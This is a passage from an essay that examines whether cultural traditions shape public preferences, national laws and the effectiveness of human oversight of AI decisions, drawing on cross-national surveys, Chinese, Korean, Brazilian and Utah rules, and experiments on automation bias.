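| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

All three groups thought control mattered. European Americans put it far ahead of connection, while Chinese respondents valued the two about equally.

The groups differed less over control than over connection. Group membership accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of control and 17 per cent for connection (eta squared). The other 95 per cent of the variation in control ratings was among people in the same group. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

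The groups differed more when Ge and colleagues asked them to choose between paired descriptions of an ideal AI. An AI with "autonomy" appealed to 76 per cent of Chinese respondents, 48 per cent of African Americans and 28 per cent of European Americans. About half of the Chinese respondents, but only a fifth of each American group, wanted AI to interact with people on its own terms rather than on terms set by people.

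These choices are hard to reconcile with the Chinese group's fairly high rating for control. Perhaps many respondents wanted a system that acts by default but that people can still stop, an arrangement called "human on the loop". The survey had no questions about stopping or overriding a system, so this is a guess.

The evidence for a link to culture is also weaker than the title suggests. The main survey left out the question about arrows, so it cannot show that individuals with a more interdependent outlook wanted less control. It also did not ask about Confucian beliefs. African Americans' answers are not a test of Ubuntu, which comes from southern Africa.

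### Choosing among principles

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems, because people who only rate ethical principles can easily call them all important. Each participant imagined receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, then chose 11 times between two systems. Each system's description listed four of 11 principles, and a statistical model estimated how much each principle influenced the choices.

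Privacy had the most influence overall, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Responsibility came sixth, and freedom and autonomy came ninth.

The estimated weights for responsibility were 0.20 in Australia, 0.16 in Germany and 0.09 in China. The weights for freedom and autonomy were 0.10, 0.02 and −0.05 in the same countries. China was significantly below the average on both, while the United States did not differ significantly from the average on either. None of these effects is large. If two systems were otherwise equally attractive, replacing the least valued principle, solidarity, with one weighted 0.20 would shift the choice from 50–50 to about 55–45. The Chinese weights don't match the differences from the average that the paper lists beside them, so it is safer to rely on their direction than on their size.

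These results don't measure how much people want human oversight. The description of "freedom and autonomy" covered free expression, active consent and protection from manipulation. "Responsibility" covered developers' legal liability for malfunctions and a policy to support whistle-blowers. Neither mentioned anyone who could override the system. The closest thing to oversight was the chance to appeal against the AI's decisions, which came under "justice and fairness". Chinese respondents gave that principle more weight than any other. They may have cared only about its other two parts, fair operation and no discrimination, but the result is little evidence that they don't value a right of appeal.

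Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups according to their choices. The largest group, at 47 per cent, showed a small preference for responsibility and no clear preference among the other principles. Chinese participants were more likely than others to belong to it, and Australians and Germans were less likely. The researchers called this group "ethically disengaged" and suggested that its members might trust institutions to handle the ethics for them.

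The experiment did not measure trust in institutions, and other explanations fit the data. Someone who clicked through without much thought would show few preferences. So would someone who cared deeply about all 11 principles, because the method measures only whether people value some principles more than others.

The same problem affects the comparison between countries. Chinese participants gave lower weights to most of the principles, which could mean they cared less or chose less consistently. They also came from a different survey platform. A statistical test showed that the countries differed in preferences, consistency or both, but could not show which.

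### Life-and-death decisions in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey with direct questions about human control. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries in early 2026. The table shows average answers to three of the questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher numbers mean more agreement in the first two columns and a more favourable view of the weapon in the third.

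| Country | Without human control, machines must never decide about life and death | As AI takes over decisions, we may lose control of our lives | It is appropriate for an AI defence system to destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.05 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.12 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.34 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.31 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.74 | 4.22 |
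| Spain | 6.09 | 5.19 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.27 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.11 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.20 | 4.98 |

People in all nine countries firmly opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. The seven Western averages were almost identical, and Taiwan's and China's were a little lower.

The apparent difference between East and West does not hold in the second column. People in Taiwan worried about losing control of their lives slightly more than Germans did, and much more than people in China. Taiwan and China share much of their Confucian and Buddhist heritage, so that heritage cannot easily explain a gap of almost a full point. Their governments and news media are very different, and those differences seem at least as likely to matter.

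The third column is hard to reconcile with the first. The weapon that acts without human intervention was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in Taiwan agreed strongly that machines must never make such decisions without human control, but rated a machine that apparently does so as fairly appropriate.

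Respondents may have thought that a "defence system" destroying "units" differed from a machine killing people. They may also have assumed that commanders would control the weapon by setting its limits in advance, a form of anticipatory oversight. Diplomats negotiating over such weapons disagree about whether this counts as human control. Either way, a respondent who demands "human control" isn't necessarily asking for a human in the loop.

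Jungherr and colleagues also examined what predicts support for military AI, combining all six uses into one score. Differences between countries made up about 5 per cent of the variation in this score, while a model based on people's attitudes, age, gender and education explained about 39 per cent. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for a more favourable view of military force.

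Differences in the make-up of each population accounted for about half of the variation between countries. For example, people in China and Taiwan expected more benefits from AI than Germans or Finns did. This optimism might explain why people in China and Taiwan were less firmly opposed to machines deciding about life and death, but the researchers did not analyze that question this way. The study also surveyed people only once, so it cannot show that optimism causes support.

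### Human-like machines in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that Japanese and Korean users were closer to Americans and Germans than to Indonesians in how human-like they found a chatbot. They had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about everyday topics such as food. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated its human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The results on connection might suggest a different pattern, in which East Asians want companions and Americans want obedient tools.

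A second experiment gave 2,400 people in six of these countries different versions of the chatbot. The more human-like versions had a name, a casual style or a warmer manner. Participants then decided how many points out of 100 to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. They entrusted no more points to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one. In Japan, giving the chatbot a name and a casual style but no extra warmth lowered people's reported trust in it and their reported willingness to use it again. Only about 100 people in each country tried each version, so this finding is tentative.

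The study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues adds to doubts that Shinto makes Japanese people feel at home with robots. But it did not ask how much control people want, either in Japan or in Nigeria, Egypt, India and Indonesia, which the other surveys leave out. Someone can enjoy a friendly chatbot and still want a reliable way to switch it off. The findings therefore cannot support or refute claims about oversight based on Ubuntu, Islamic law or Hindu thought.

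### What people meant by control

An average rating for control also hides differences between tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about AI agents that could handle 45 tasks at home and at work. Participants were more willing to hand over communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional tasks, so the same person might let an agent book her flight but not adjust her medication.

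Chinese and American respondents might agree about factories and disagree about health, but the average across the six systems would not show this. Ge and colleagues could not detect such patterns because they had only about 20 people per group for each system.

The American survey also asked an open question about how people would like an AI to do each task, but only of those who wanted it to do at least part of the task. In 66 per cent of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 per cent they asked the AI to do the work itself (an answer could count towards both). They explicitly kept the right to review, approve, override or make the final decision in just 9 per cent. One participant wanted the AI to check a leak and would then make sure everything looked right.

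Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while humans stay involved or keep the final say. The 9 per cent figure is weak evidence for the claim about the final say, though many people may take it for granted and not mention it. In the other surveys, where researchers ask whether control is important, nearly everyone agrees, but few people bring it up unprompted.

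The questions also don't specify who should have control. Ge and colleagues asked whether "people" should control the AI, and "people" could mean its users, its makers or a government agency. An oversight rule has to specify who has control, but a respondent who wants strict state supervision and one who wants her own off switch could both answer 5.

Most respondents also imagined themselves as users who would benefit from the system. Carroll and colleagues asked some participants to imagine applying for a loan, which is closer to the position of an affected person. But they did not ask anyone to imagine that the system had just refused them by mistake, which is when people may care most about reaching a human.

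### Samples and translation

The Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' main survey were younger than the European Americans (32 on average, compared with 40), more likely to be men (70 per cent, compared with 46 per cent), and placed themselves higher on an income scale. When the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, the gap between the groups in the importance they placed on control shrank only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44 points. Those characteristics and group membership together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in how important participants considered control.

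A third of the Chinese participants failed attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The researchers excluded those who failed, and report that including them gave the same results.

All these surveys were online. Jungherr and colleagues set quotas for age, gender and region, so their samples resemble each country's adult internet users fairly well. But the surveys leave out people who rarely go online, some of whom depend on the welfare offices and clinics where AI may soon make decisions.

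Translation could also account for some of the smaller differences. Ipsos translated the military survey from German into English, then from English into the other languages. The version for Taiwan of the statement about life and death refers to control by humans, while the version for China uses a term closer to "manpower control". The averages for Taiwan and China differ by only 0.22 points, so the wording might explain the difference. Jungherr and colleagues checked whether the six questions on military uses worked the same way in every country and concluded that comparisons of averages are only approximate.

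People also use rating scales differently. If Chinese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, their average for control would fall towards the middle even if they valued control as much as European Americans. This could explain part of the gap in control, but not the gap in connection, where the Chinese average was further from the middle than the European American average.

### From preferences to rules

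If people in China do want slightly less control over AI than Americans do, a company could reasonably sell a home assistant that takes more initiative by default in Beijing than in Boston. The company should still let each customer change the setting, because people within each country differ far more than the two countries do on average.

A welfare agency is in a different position because a claimant whose benefits it has wrongly stopped has a complaint even if most of her neighbours are content to leave such decisions to a machine. In the liberal view, her right to a hearing protects her from such a majority. The religious duty to answer to God and the Confucian duty to remonstrate do not depend on majority opinion either.

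High public support for human control does not show that it improves results. Nearly everyone might want a human to check AI medical diagnoses, and the checks might still make the diagnoses worse. Opinion surveys do not measure whether overseers catch errors.

Preferences can also reflect what people have learned to expect. Stoljar's concern about preferences formed under oppression could apply in any of these countries. But if a regulator used it to dismiss every answer she disliked, she would have no reason to ask people at all. She could learn more by describing a mistaken refusal, explaining who could correct it under each arrangement and how long that would take, and asking people in each country which arrangement they would choose.

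National averages are least useful where a smaller community claims its own authority. A survey of 1,000 New Zealanders would probably include only a handful of members of any one iwi. Even if most of the 1,000 were happy for a company to train AI on Māori recordings, that would not be consent from the iwi whose elders made them.

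## Do national laws on oversight follow local traditions?

Laws could differ more between cultures than opinions do, because their drafters may draw on a national tradition more deliberately than survey respondents do. The usual way to explain such differences is to sort countries into individualist and communal ones. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built the best-known scale from surveys of IBM staff around 1970. His scores for individualism were 91 for the United States, 46 for Japan, 38 for Brazil and 18 for South Korea.

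If laws follow these differences, individualist countries should give each person a stronger right to have a human review decisions about them. Communal countries should give a weaker right or none, or assign the review to a family, village or other group. The hypothesis fails if communal countries grant the individual right and individualist ones withhold it. It also looks doubtful if a country's rule changes direction within a year or two, since cultures change much more slowly.

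### The right to refuse a machine's decision

China passed its main privacy law in August 2021. Article 24, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), covers automated decisions that have a major influence on someone's rights and interests, such as a bank's software rejecting a mortgage application. The affected person may demand an explanation and may refuse to let an organisation decide by automated means alone. This right is much like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

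As written, the Chinese right is broader than the European one in one respect, because Article 24 has no list of exceptions, although a later article lets other laws and regulations limit people's say over their information. The Chinese right is weaker once the woman has refused, because Article 24 doesn't guarantee her a hearing or specify what the human must do. An employee who copied the software's answer might satisfy it.

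South Korea's privacy law is more definite. According to the text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, when a person refuses an automated decision, the organisation must drop it or take steps such as having a human process the case again, unless it has a compelling reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply where the decision rests on consent, a legal duty or a contract, and these exceptions are roughly the same as the European ones. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) reports that the Philippines also has a qualified right against solely automated decisions and a right to request human review.

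The hypothesis that national laws on oversight follow local traditions fails the simplest test. Writers on culture usually class all three societies as communal, but each of these laws gives the right to the individual, and none makes a family or neighbourhood association the reviewer. The United States, which is at the top of Hofstede's individualism scale, has no general federal right of this kind.

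### Judges, committees and users in China

The hypothesis also predicts that communal societies will place oversight with groups, but Chinese courts place it with individuals. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) barred AI from deciding any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and let judges use a system's results only as a reference. Whoever makes the decision is accountable for it, and users may stop using the system at any time.

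The court also wants AI to help supervise judges, for instance by detecting irregularities and warning of rulings that deviate from the usual standards. It does not count disagreement with AI as a deviation. But a program that recommends similar cases and one that flags unusual rulings may well rely on the same past judgments, so a judge who rejects the first program's recommendations could be flagged by the second. Nevada's plan to investigate every discrepancy between a benefits referee and an AI tool would put similar pressure on the referee to agree with the tool.

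Confucians, Catholics and liberals could each support the rule for judges for their own reasons, and so could a ruling party that wants a named person to blame for each judgment. The rule's existence is therefore little evidence that any one of these views produced it.

China's new ethics committees fit the hypothesis better. Ten government departments issued the rules for them in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides a full translation. Universities, hospitals and companies that do AI work with ethical risks must submit each project to their own committee or one at an outside review centre. At least five members must attend a full review. Among other things, they consider whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation.

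The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes, or reject it. It then rechecks the project, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end it. State-organised experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

The Chinese rules assign oversight to a committee that hardly represents the community. Its members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, but the rules reserve no seat for patients, relatives or residents. A developer may appeal a rejection within three working days. A patient who fears a project can report a violation of the rules but cannot appeal an approval. Hospitals in Europe and the United States have long used committees to review medical research, so the design need not come from Chinese ideas about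 community.

In May 2026 three Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator, issued a policy on AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make by itself. For example, an agent handling a shopkeeper's orders might choose a courier by itself and ask her before paying a new supplier, but never sign a lease. She would also keep the final say over whatever it does by itself.

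This is anticipatory oversight, and it protects the user. If a bank uses an agent to assess borrowers, the bank is the user and keeps the right to make the final decision. The borrower still has to rely on Article 24 of the privacy law for protection.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to ensure human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). They must also have a plan to explain results, measures to protect users and documents that prove their safety work. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), high-impact AI covers systems used in energy, medical devices, hiring, loans, school assessment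 and decisions by public bodies that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

The South Korean government's detailed rules greatly narrow the AI Framework Act's supervision duty. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported the day before the Act took effect that a system counts as controllable, and falls outside the high-impact category, if a human intervenes in the final decision. A lender whose software refuses applicants automatically would have to supervise the software and explain its results. If an employee had to confirm each refusal, the software would no longer be high-impact, and both duties would disappear.

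Exempting the company from high-impact duties makes sense if the employee really judges each case. But if she approves whatever the software proposes, the company avoids all of those duties by adding a nominal approval step. This loophole is more harmful in one way than the similar one in the GDPR, because it removes duties that were supposed to make human supervision effective.

Critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* pointed out that South Korea's draft rules classed hospitals, employers and banks as "users" of AI, with no duty even to explain how they use it. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, concludes that the ministry turned a law meant to protect affected persons into one that protects users from their AI suppliers. Many of those users are sophisticated firms that control how the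 system operates. A rejected job applicant would then depend mainly on the older privacy law. A presidential council has since called for amendments to the Act.

### Japan, India, Vietnam and the African Union

Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. It relies on government guidance and cooperation and sets no penalties, so it gives overseers no enforceable powers and affected people no right to review. This fits the prediction for a communal society, but Britain, which scored 89 on Hofstede's individualism scale, has also preferred light rules for particular sectors to a general AI law.

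India's government concluded in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 that the country did not yet need a separate AI law. It wants existing regulators, such as those for finance or health, to deal with AI in their own fields. The guidelines call for human oversight under a principle called "People First", but another of their seven principles favours innovation over restraint. Someone in India who is refused a loan by an AI system would have to seek a remedy under banking, consumer or privacy law.

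Vietnam, unlike Japan, has a binding rule on human oversight of AI. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. Under the law's principles, AI does not replace human authority and responsibility, and people must keep control and be able to intervene. Vietnam shares much of its Confucian and Buddhist heritage with Japan, so that heritage alone cannot explain the difference.

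The African Union's 2024 AI strategy does not bind its 55 member states. Each state would have to pass its own rules, so the strategy cannot show whether African governments would let a village or a residents' association oversee AI.

### Brazil and Utah

Brazil's privacy law of August 2018 gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made by a machine alone. That December, a temporary presidential decree removed the words "by a natural person". Congress restored the requirement for a human reviewer in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it that July, and Congress let the veto stand. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but another program may carry it out.

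Brazil's policy on human review changed direction three times in a little over a year, too quickly for changes in Brazilian culture to be the cause. The government gave commercial reasons for vetoing compulsory human review, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit.

Utah's acne pilot is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it reduces human review in a highly individualist country. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026, in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", that the state lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then reviews only a weekly sample.

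The physician starts in the loop and moves towards periodic checks. Later patients have less protection from a physician than earlier ones, although their skin is no less likely to react badly. Preset limits partly make up for this, since the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

The early stages may also include too few patients to reveal rare mistakes. If the system would give a harmful prescription to one patient in 100, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 prescriptions is harmful. The chance of seeing no harmful prescription falls below 1 per cent by the 500th patient, but for a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, it is still about 61 per cent at that point. These figures assume that patients' risks are independent and that the physician recognises every mistake. The remaining risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but the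 same schedule would be much harder to defend for heart drugs.

The individualism hypothesis is useful only if it specifies in advance which kind of individualism leads to which rule. Utah's policy of letting adults choose a machine if they like is also individualist, on one liberal view. But if individualism predicts both compulsory human review in Europe and freedom from it in Utah, no law could count against the hypothesis.

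### Who oversees, when, and with what power

The table compares the rules on the four questions any oversight rule has to settle. "Open" means the rule or principle itself leaves the question undecided.

| Rule | Who oversees | What triggers review | Overseer's power | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, privacy law, 2021 | Open | The affected person refuses a solely automated decision | Open | The organisation and regulators |
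| China, courts, 2022 | The judge | Every case | Makes the decision | The court system |
| China, ethics rules, 2026 | A committee of experts | A new project, then regular checks | Approve, change, reject, suspend or end | Its institution and the state |
| China, agent policy, 2026 | The user | A decision reserved for the user or needing authorisation | Final decision | Open |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | People the company arranges | Open | Open | The company and the ministry |
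| South Korea, privacy law | A person at the organisation | The affected person refuses or asks for an explanation | Process the case again | The organisation and the regulator |
| Japan, AI law, 2025 | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Left to guidance |
| India, guidelines, 2025 | Left to each sector | Left to each sector | Left to each sector | Regulators in each sector |
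| Vietnam, AI law's principles | "People" in general | Open | Control and intervene | Open |
| African Union, strategy, 2024 | Left to member states | Left to member states | Left to member states | Left to member states |
| Brazil, privacy law since 2019 | A person or a machine | The affected person asks | Review the decision | The organisation and the regulator |
| Utah, acne pilot, 2026 | A physician | Every prescription, later a sample | Approve at first, later check afterwards | The state that approved the pilot |

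Within China alone, oversight falls to four different kinds of overseer, so "the Chinese approach" is too broad a category for a theory about culture. What is being overseen explains much of the difference, because a criminal verdict, a research project and a shopping agent call for different overseers in any country.

None of the rules gives a family or a local community the power to review a decision. This counts against the idea that communal societies place oversight with groups, at least in national law. Communities that do oversee AI systems, such as the tribes of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, act under their own authority.

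### Laws that name a tradition

A law may still draw on a local tradition for its reasons, even if its procedures resemble those of other countries. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI are the most discussed example. According to CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), they give people the right to reject an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and shut the system down. They also state that humans are ultimately responsible, and call for developers to comply with "national or regional ethics". They specify no penalties or means of enforcement.

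In *The Morally Noble Person Is Not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) finds many references to Confucian thought in these norms, including harmony, friendliness between humans and computers, and the call for self-reflection and self-discipline. She connects them with a saying in the *Analects* that a noble person is in harmony with others without conforming to them. On this reading, harmony needs disagreement, which would support an overseer who contradicts the machine.

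The norms' general provisions do not mention Confucius. Di Toro notes that "harmonious society" was a slogan of China's president Hu Jintao from 2004, so officials could have taken the phrase from recent politics. "Self-discipline" is a common term in Chinese regulation, and the 2026 agent policy uses it to mean that companies should police themselves. Her reading shows that a Confucian can make sense of the norms, but showing that Confucian ideas shaped them would take evidence from the drafters.

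She also contrasts Chinese texts with a set of European guidelines that gives humans a unique moral primacy. A 2022 position paper from China's foreign ministry calls for "people-centered" AI without claiming such primacy. The difference may matter for the moral standing of machines, but it has not led Chinese officials to ask for less control. The 2021 norms require AI to stay under human control at all times.

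China's Supreme People's Court is more open about its sources. Its 2022 opinions begin with Xi Jinping Thought and require courts to build the Core Socialist Values into judicial AI. Chinese official socialism has a history and internal disputes, like other traditions, so this may be the clearest case of a government tying an oversight rule to a tradition. Most writers on culture and AI have a different tradition in mind when they discuss China.

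The stated purposes of South Korea's AI Basic Act are to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, with no mention of Confucian ethics. India's guidelines call their principles *sutras*, a Sanskrit word for short teachings, but one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", is not a Hindu or Buddhist doctrine. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter names a Māori perspective, the African Union's strategy mentions Ubuntu, and the Riyadh Charter addresses the Islamic world. None of these three binds anyone who has not agreed to follow it, and governments seem more willing to name a tradition when they cannot be sued over what it requires.

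### Copying, trade, industry and state control

Copying explains the spread of individual rights better than culture does. Park describes how South Korea modelled its AI law on the EU's but made the duties milder. The science ministry wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its own authority over AI, and it needed the support of campaign groups and progressive lawmakers. The term "high-impact" came from a Canadian bill that expired before it could pass. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* disputes that the Act derives from EU law. Both accounts can be partly right, since the Act's structure was borrowed from Europe and the ministry then changed how it works.

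Shared technical problems also make national laws more alike. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares more than 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia and finds overlapping requirements. One of the main difficulties it identifies is that rules require human control over systems whose purpose is to act without it, a problem regulators face in Seoul as much as in Brussels.

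Trade does not fully explain why other countries adopt rules on automated decisions like the GDPR's. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy protection it considers adequate, which gives governments a reason to imitate the GDPR. But it approved Japan in 2019 although Japanese privacy law had no general right against automated decisions, and South Korea in 2021, before the Korean parliament added such a right in 2023. Access to European data therefore did not depend on this rule, though companies that sell in Europe may still prefer similar rules at home.

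Industrial policy best explains why governments loosen oversight. Besides narrowing its AI law, South Korea delayed fines for at least a year and limited investigations to exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that the government even changed the name of the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI *Strategy* Committee. Brazil's veto, Japan's soft law and India's preference for innovation fit this explanation too, although the four countries have very different religious and philosophical histories.

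China's courts have made a similar choice about liability. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that someone harmed by AI must generally prove that a person or company was at fault, unless existing law provides otherwise. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry. AI itself cannot be liable, and the official principle is that humans are ultimately responsible. But a victim may receive nothing if everyone took reasonable care, which leaves the responsibility gap open.

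A shortage of professionals can explain why governments want AI in a service, but not whether they let it make the final decision. China's Supreme People's Court hopes AI will greatly reduce judges' administrative work by 2030, yet it insists that judges decide every case. Utah is willing to let a machine decide when the condition is minor and the machine chooses from a short list. The stakes of the decision explain this difference at least as well as any contrast between Chinese and American culture.

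The state's desire for control is the most plausible explanation for some of China's rules. Projects that need a second ethics review include systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as well as systems that endanger health. Ethics committees report to state departments, and sector regulators decide where AI agents may operate in sensitive fields. A government that fears losing control of society has reason to demand human control over AI and to decide which humans have it. This motive does not fully explain the right to refuse an automated decision, which also helps borrowers with no political importance.

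Culture could still affect oversight in ways that a comparison of legal texts would miss. Korean applicants might be slow to refuse a bank's decision, or Chinese committee members might hesitate to reject a senior colleague's project. Drafting records could also show that a legislator persuaded others with arguments from filial piety or the *Analects*. Park's history of the Korean law instead describes a ministry, campaigners, industry and academics, with interests similar to those of the groups involved in EU lawmaking.

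## Does human oversight work, and does culture change how well it works?

A law can give an overseer the power to override an AI system, but this helps the affected person only if the overseer notices and corrects the system's mistakes. Most studies suggest that people do this unreliably. The effect of culture is much less clear. Attitudes to automation vary widely between countries, but few researchers have measured whether overseers in one country catch more errors than those in another.

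### Why a right to override often changes little

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require officials to keep their discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm and also weigh other information. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require.

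One reason to doubt that human oversight works is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. It can also make people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias, but Green cites research in which it persisted even after people were explicitly told to check the machine's work.

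People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often reject a risk tool's advice to release a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight. A reviewer may nearly always agree with an algorithm because it is nearly always right, but some official guidance would treat her as a rubber stamp. If her employer responded by setting her a quota of disagreements, her decisions would get worse.

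Reviewing an algorithm's decisions is also difficult in itself. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Reviewers may have only a minute for each case. They may also see only the record the algorithm used, so they can't tell if it belongs to someone else with the same name. Explaining the algorithm's output may not help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

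Reviewers often take the blame as well. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, but the chief himself put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because they chose to put such a system into use. A rule that requires a human reviewer closes the responsibility gap on paper, but it can do so unfairly, because leaders can avoid blame more easily when there is always a junior employee to accuse.

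Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the justification. This would place the burden on the people who choose the system. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his criticism does not cover anticipatory oversight, in which people set a system's limits beforehand. He also reviews some evidence that oversight can work. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

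### Discriminatory advice in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran one of the largest experiments on whether overseers stop discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

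The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would add well or repay generously. The "generic" version considered gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair version, and a third had advice from the generic version. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those who used the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

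The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair version and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

The warning makes these results more troubling. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the advice influenced these professionals even though they knew exactly what was wrong with it.

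However, the professionals often rejected the software's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main pattern as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The professionals' choices still picked up the software's bias, although they followed its advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

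The experiment provides almost no evidence about cultural differences in oversight. The only difference Gaudeul and colleagues report between the countries is that Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones, so both groups favored their own nationality. The researchers do not report whether Italians or Germans followed the software more.

The experiment also paid people for picking productive applicants and reliable borrowers, not for preventing discrimination. Overseers with clear instructions to prevent it might do better. But in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and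 may perpetuate it.

### What helps overseers

Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14, which Leiden University (2026) summarises, groups the law's oversight requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A recruiter with full authority and excellent training may still approve everything if she has 40 seconds per applicant.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can also reduce the risk of automation bias. It compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The West Point group was less prone to automation bias, and its views of AI were closer to what the technology deserved. But the academy selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before any training. The paper also notes that senior commanders could cause accidents by adopting a bad system,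 however careful its operators are.

Another promising measure is to ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved results, though he doubts that any such technique will fully solve the problem.

Human judgement may be most useful where the facts are unclear. HIIG, a German research institute, conducted a case study of credit lending and found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant's income fell last year because she was on parental leave. A case study can show what loan officers contribute, but not whether they correct more decisions than they make worse.

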